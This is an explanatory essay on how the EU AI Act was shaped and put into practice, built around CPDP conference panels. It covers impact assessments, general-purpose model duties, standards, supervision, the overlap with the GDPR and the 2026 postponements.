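The session run by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on the rights of civil-society groups, focused on who should be consulted. The speakers were Schäfer, Smith, Laura Galindo of Meta and Jana Gajdosova of FRA. The organisers wanted participation to be "meaningful, and not performative", and named civil society's lack of power over decisions and the speed of companies' product development as obstacles.

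Three weeks later, Parliament voted for a broad impact assessment duty in Article 29a of its text. In September 2023 the Brussels Privacy Hub, which had co-organised the conference's opening night, published an appeal by more than a hundred academics to keep the assessment in the law. The academics asked for clear criteria, public summaries, a role for independent authorities and the participation of affected people, especially vulnerable people. The negotiators kept the assessment but narrowed it considerably.

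| | Parliament's Article 29a, June 2023 | Final Article 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Deployers of all listed high-risk systems except those for critical infrastructure | With the same exception, public bodies and private providers of public services; also users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
| What they assess | Purpose, people affected, legality, effects on rights and the environment, harm to vulnerable groups, a plan to reduce harm | How and how often they will use the system, people affected, specific risks of harm, human oversight, what happens if harm occurs |
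| Whom they consult | Representatives of the people affected and bodies such as equality authorities, with six weeks to reply; small firms exempt | Nobody, though the preamble suggests involving affected groups and experts |
| If they cannot plan to reduce the harm | They must not use the system | No such rule |
| Who sees the result | A public summary from public authorities and the largest platforms | The supervisory authority; also a public summary from public authorities, except in policing, migration and asylum |

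Article 27 applies, for example, to a city welfare office that buys software to score claimants on whether they are still entitled to housing benefit. The office must write down who could be harmed, such as parents whose irregular working hours make their income look suspicious. It must also name the people who will check the scores and set up a way to complain. It then sends the results to the supervisory authority and puts a summary in the public database. It does not have to speak to any claimants. If the assessment predicts serious harm, Article 27 does not itself stop the office from going ahead, although discrimination law may.

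A private logistics company that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to do an impact assessment under Article 27, even though its software is high-risk. The company must tell applicants about the system, have trained staff oversee it and keep its logs. It will probably also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which may cover some of the same issues. If a city buys the same software to hire clerks, it has to do the Article 27 assessment because it is a public body.

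Treating the state more strictly makes some sense, since nobody can take a benefit claim to a competing welfare office. But a job applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last is no better off because the employer is private, and if many employers buy the same product, she may face it again elsewhere. Parliament's version would have covered both deployers. Under the final law, neither has to comply before 2 December 2027, which Mills (2026) gives as the new date for listed high-risk uses in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

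### General-purpose AI

The Commission modelled its draft on EU product law, in which a provider states what its product is for and that intended purpose determines the rules. This works for software that reads X-rays or ranks applicants. A large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can write a wedding speech, sort CVs and summarise an asylum interview. A law based on intended uses can leave the model out, which misses faults that spread from one model into thousands of products, or it can make the provider prepare for every risky use anyone might find, which is practically impossible.

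Natali Helberger (University of Amsterdam) and Nicholas Diakopoulos had made a similar criticism in February 2023. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, likewise found that regulators had written their rules with conventional AI in mind. They proposed some minimum duties for all large generative models but wanted stricter duties to apply to concrete high-risk uses.

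Helberger spoke on Microsoft's panel about "complex AI value chains", meaning the series of organisations that build, adapt and use a model. The other speakers were Peter Cihon of GitHub, where programmers share code, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Christoph Schuhmann of LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for training image models. Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft moderated. Microsoft owns GitHub and had invested heavily in OpenAI, so it had an interest at several points in the chain. According to the panel's description, rules written for a single developer "might be poorly fit for purpose".

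They had to discuss who should bear the duties when, for example, a laboratory trains a language model, a start-up adapts it to screen CVs, and an employer uses the result. The argument for putting the duties on the start-up and the employer is that only they know what the model will be used for. But only the laboratory knows the training data and can correct the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that control depends on how a developer releases its model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a developer that publishes the model for download cannot take it back.

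The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied high-risk requirements, in a form still to be worked out, to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses. But a provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), published a month before the conference, opposed letting developers escape responsibility through a standard disclaimer. A company can easily write such a disclaimer, but a start-up using its system still could not inspect the training data.

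Parliament's text of June 2023 instead put duties on the model itself, whatever its use. It would have required every provider of a "foundation model" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of such rules. In December, the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

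Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. In the example, the start-up provides a high-risk system and must meet the high-risk requirements, with the help of the laboratory's information. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can also become a provider.

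Article 51 defines which models have "systemic risk", mainly by their capabilities. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on), and then by six. For 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is over it. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft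 and attack.

Microsoft's other panel, on fundamental rights, is also relevant to that division. Julie Brill of Microsoft was to speak with Leonardo Cervera-Navas of the EDPS, Karolina Mojzesowicz of the Commission and Deirdre Mulligan of the White House. According to the description, "we cannot afford to halt AI innovation", and the speakers were to consider how future laws should divide responsibility between companies and regulators. In the final law, systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so providers of the most capable models must check for such effects. Providers of other general-purpose models have no such duty, though Parliament had wanted one for all foundation models.

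LAION and GitHub campaigned in 2023 for lighter rules for open-source developers. They argued that people who share models freely cannot do compliance work for users they have never met, and that openness lets outsiders find faults. But anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. The final law exempts open-source providers from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless their model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. Articles 51–55 do not apply to LAION's datasets, because they are not models, and GitHub does not become a provider just by hosting someone else's model.

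The panel's title referred to training data as "text and data mining". Since 2019, EU copyright law has let research organisations copy works for automated analysis, and it lets others do so unless the rights holder objects. The AI Act requires providers to respect these objections but leaves the copyright exceptions unchanged. The public summary of training data need not list individual works, so a novelist may learn that a model was trained on a large collection of books without finding out whether hers was among them.

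AlgorithmWatch's panel on the environmental and social harms of AI, whose speakers included the MEP Kim van Sparrentak, discussed how regulation could take sustainability into account. The final law requires providers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, which the authorities can request but the public cannot see.

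## May 2024 and after: putting the adopted law into practice

CPDP's May 2024 edition opened the morning after the Council's final vote on the AI Act, so speakers there could no longer change the text. The remaining work was to turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions, choose the authorities that would check compliance, and make it work alongside the GDPR.

The conference had a new name, CPDP.ai, and a new venue, the Tour & Taxis site. In the programme's opening letter, De Hert and Thierry Vandenbussche, an interim director, explained that the old venue, Les Halles de Schaerbeek, would now host only cultural events. Tour & Taxis also had more space. Their only explanation for the name was that they drew inspiration from "the pulse of the times".

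The organisers gave fuller reasons for the theme, "To govern or to be governed, that is the question", in the call for panels, Privacy Salon's *CPDP2024*. They asked "Is AI governable?", who should govern it, and what AI might itself govern. They also asked how to avoid repeating mistakes made with the GDPR.

Proposals were due on 8 December 2023, the day the negotiators reached their political deal, so most organisers must have written theirs without knowing what the deal contained. Even so, 44 of the 126 panels and workshops in the final programme mention the AI Act, seven of them in the title, compared with only two titles in 2023. The programme lists the speakers and the questions they were to discuss, but doesn't record what they said.

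On the opening night, the Center for AI and Digital Policy was to give awards to EDRi for its campaign against biometric surveillance, and to the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Alessandro Mantelero for the academics' appeal on impact assessments. Both campaigns had only partly succeeded.

### Technical standards

The AI Act requires hiring software, for example, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but does not specify the level. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The Commission asks two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares the drafts. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence that the provider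 does not comply. Providers can choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by their own means that they comply.

Standards matter even more for biometric systems, because a provider may check its own system if it fully applies the harmonised standards but must usually bring in an outside body if it does not.

A panel at the May 2023 edition, "Technical Standards and the AI Act: Legitimate and Sufficient?", raised doubts in its title about who writes the standards under this arrangement and whether a technical document can settle a question of rights at all.

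Suppose hiring software shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. A standard can prescribe how many applicants to test and how to calculate the ratio between the two rates, here 0.8. Whether the gap is lawful depends on what caused it and whether the employer can justify the criterion behind it, which a court has to decide in a dispute. For its 2024 panel, FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on hiring algorithms, asked whether "nuanced legal non-discrimination norms" can become numerical requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's own requirements, so a provider can follow every standard and still sell software that leads an employer to break discrimination law.

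There is still a good case for standards. Without them, a start-up with ten employees would have to guess what "appropriate" means, while a large competitor could pay lawyers to argue about it. Engineers who build AI systems know which tests work, and a committee can revise a standard faster than the EU can amend a law. These arguments are convincing for record-keeping, documentation or resistance to attack, but much weaker for deciding how many more errors one group of people should have to accept than another.

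Two of the 2024 sessions dealt with who writes the standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, invited Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, Thierry Boulangé of the Commission, Emilia Tantar for small businesses and Sebastian Hallensleben of JTC 21. They were to rate how inclusive AI standardisation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The Commission had explicitly asked CEN and CENELEC to involve groups such as consumers and workers, and JTC 21 had set up a task group for this.

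The consultancy Ernst & Young ran a workshop on the same problem, led by its employee Ansgar Koene. Its organisers wrote that the experts who draft standards are "predominantly affiliated with large private sector organizations", and that the people the law should protect are largely absent. Ernst & Young is itself a large private company. Inviting the absent groups is not enough, because a trade union with one AI specialist cannot follow every working group for years. The workshop's results were to go to JTC 21.

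The ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, asked whether standards and "regulatory learning" would be enough to protect fundamental rights. Regulatory learning means improving the rules using what authorities find out in sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision. A hospital trial might show that a system for sorting emergency patients makes more mistakes with people who speak the local language badly. Someone would then have to work that finding into a standard that also applies to credit scoring. The organisers feared that lessons from different sectors and countries could break up the consensus on which a common standard depends. Dave Lewis of ADAPT moderated, and the speakers were David Filip of Huawei, Tatjana Evas and Sven Schade of the Commission, and Deirdre Ahern of Trinity College Dublin.

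The standards are also very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. This first standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own procedures, so it will not settle what counts as a fair or accurate result.

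### Supervision

Under the AI Act, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state largely chooses its own authorities, but for AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, it must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions of independence. Financial supervisors normally oversee AI systems used by banks, and the EDPS oversees those used by the EU's own institutions.

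At a 2024 panel organised by ALTEP-DP, a project at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, speakers discussed what happens when these roles overlap. Rocco Saverino moderated, and the speakers were Maria Magierska of the European University Institute, Brendan Van Alsenoy of the EDPS, Giulia Gentile of the University of Essex and Miguel Valle del Olmo of Spain's representation to the EU. The organisers expected some countries to rely on data protection authorities and others to create new bodies. The Dutch data protection authority already coordinated the country's oversight of algorithms, while Spain had set up a separate AI agency.

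Data protection authorities have years of experience with automated decisions and are independent of the government. But few have engineers who can judge whether the AI in a lift is safe, and many already struggle with their GDPR caseload. The Dutch authority organised two panels on supervision. For one of them, its staff wrote that regulators "cannot keep up with the scale of use" of generative AI, and that the companies building the models are too far removed from where people use them.

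The Open Universiteit, a Dutch university, held a panel on lessons from the GDPR, which the organisers said "did not fully deliver" effective enforcement. Michael Veale of University College London moderated, and the speakers were Eva Lachnit of the Dutch authority, René Mahieu of the Open Universiteit, Karolina Mojzesowicz of the Commission and the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner. A known problem with the GDPR is that the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads most cross-border cases. Many large technology companies have that office in Ireland, so the authority in Dublin often handles complaints from cities such as Vienna or Paris.

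The AI Act avoids part of this problem. If an Irish company sells faulty hiring software to an employer in Lyon, the French authority can investigate the software and have it taken off the French market. If another country objects, the Commission decides. For general-purpose models, the Commission is the only supervisor from the start. The drawback is that 27 countries may read the same requirement differently, at least until there are standards or court rulings.

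The AI Office also has to decide which models pose "systemic risk", the subject of a Microsoft panel called "FLOPs and beyond". Tjade Stroband of Microsoft moderated, and the speakers were Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, Yordanka Ivanova of the Commission, Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. They were to discuss what the Office could consider besides the amount of computing used in training, such as the number of users or the quality of the data. A company can calculate the amount of computing before anyone uses the model, but it is an indirect measure, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

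Supervision does not compensate the people harmed, so BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, held a session on who must prove what when an AI system causes harm. The speakers were Jan Rempala of BusinessEurope, the law professor Peter Rott, Miika Blinn of the German consumer federation and Marieke Sluijters of the Dutch economics ministry. The organisers warned that claimants would find it very hard to prove a fault in an opaque system. The Commission had proposed an AI liability directive to make this easier, but the proposal had stalled by May 2024 and the Commission later withdrew it. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will help people injured by defective software but not those who lose a job offer because of it.

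### The overlap with the GDPR

Many systems, such as the software a bank buys to score loan applicants, have to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. If the software alone turns an applicant down, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation, and the data protection authority deals with the case. If an employee turns her down with the software's help, she will usually have to rely on the AI Act for one, and the financial supervisor will probably deal with the case.

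CDSL, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called its panel "Legal Uncertainty Despite EU Regulation". The organisers argued that AI benefits from ever more data while data protection restricts how data can be used, and that "conflict is inevitable". Franck Dumortier moderated, and the speakers were Vagelis Papakonstantinou, Indra Spiecker of the University of Cologne, Juliano Maranhão of the European University Institute and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon of the Brussels Privacy Hub. CDSL later posted a video of the session.

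Some overlapping requirements of the AI Act and the GDPR are compatible. For example, the AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, while the GDPR bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A company can comply with both by keeping the logs for the required period and then deleting what it no longer needs.

Training large language models is harder to reconcile with the GDPR. At a panel organised by the University of Grenoble, speakers from OpenAI, Google, the French data protection authority CNIL and a law firm discussed what legal basis a company has for training on personal data and how it can make a model "un-learn" something. If a model wrongly links a man to a crime, the GDPR gives him a right to have the error corrected. But the error is not stored in one place, as it would be in a database, so the company may only be able to block certain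 answers, and the AI Act has no rule on whether that is enough.

KU Leuven's panel made a more radical proposal, to turn the GDPR into a general European data law whose duties depend on the risk of harm. Michiel Fierens moderated, and the speakers were Felix Bieker of a German data protection authority, Nadya Purtova of Utrecht University and Christina Michelakaki of the Future of Privacy Forum. The GDPR applies only to personal data, a term that the courts have read broadly. A law based on harm could also cover cases where anonymous data is used to people's detriment, such as a city using anonymous statistics to cut services in a poor neighbourhood.

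A harm-based law could also weaken rights that do not depend on harm. An employee can now ask for a copy of the data her employer holds about her without explaining why. Under a harm-based law, the employer could reply that the risk to her is low. The AI Act already ties most of its duties to risk, which is one reason to keep a second law that does not.

The EDPS asked how the data protection impact assessment and the new fundamental rights impact assessment would fit together. The Act partly resolves this by letting a deployer reuse what it wrote for the first assessment and add only what is missing. A welfare office that has described its scoring software for the GDPR does not have to describe it again, but it may still have to add, for instance, how claimants can complain.

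A panel organised by the journal Privacy in Germany discussed the burden of these procedures. Its organisers argued that large American companies had coped with the GDPR better than expected, while small firms and NGOs struggled with the paperwork. They suspected legislators of writing procedural rules to avoid deciding which business models to forbid. The AI Act bans some practices outright, but the criticism fits its high-risk rules fairly well.

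### The law by December 2026

A year later, the conference returned to the same problems in more practical form. The schedule of CPDP (2025) includes a session on compliance and enforcement, one on sandboxes, and one by the EDPS on combining the AI Act with the GDPR. Bocconi University asked who should carry out fundamental rights impact assessments and how. A workshop on the same subject was subtitled "Let's Get Serious!". Microsoft organised a panel on the code of practice for general-purpose models, then still a draft.

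Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign, and Meta declined. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission treats the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following it brings no presumption of conformity. In theory, a company that follows the code could therefore still be fined, though it would be awkward for the Commission to punish a company for doing what the Commission had recommended.

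The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for the first year. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, restrict its sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

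In an early test of the Act, the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members. The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, was on the programme of two CPDP panels in 2024.

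Meanwhile, the legislators postponed much of the Act. In June 2026, a few weeks after that year's CPDP, Parliament approved the "digital omnibus" on AI, which amends the Act. The Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
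|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI for intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

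The omnibus also simplifies duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions and risk-based approach as unchanged, but it is too general to show whether any wording on biometrics changed. The new dates do affect biometrics. The ban on live facial recognition by police has applied since February 2025, but the AI Act's requirement that police get approval for many searches of recorded footage is part of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply until December 2027.

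Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only given itself more time. She is right that a later date does not make a requirement clearer or cheaper to meet. But the delay does affect the people these systems assess. A job applicant whom software ranks unfairly in 2027 will have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, because the employer's duties under the AI Act will not yet apply.

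There has been some progress on how to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, which the omnibus also postponed. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores, and may not average the results across rights. If a benefits system is very likely to discriminate but hardly affects free expression, an average would hide the discrimination by making the system look moderately risky.
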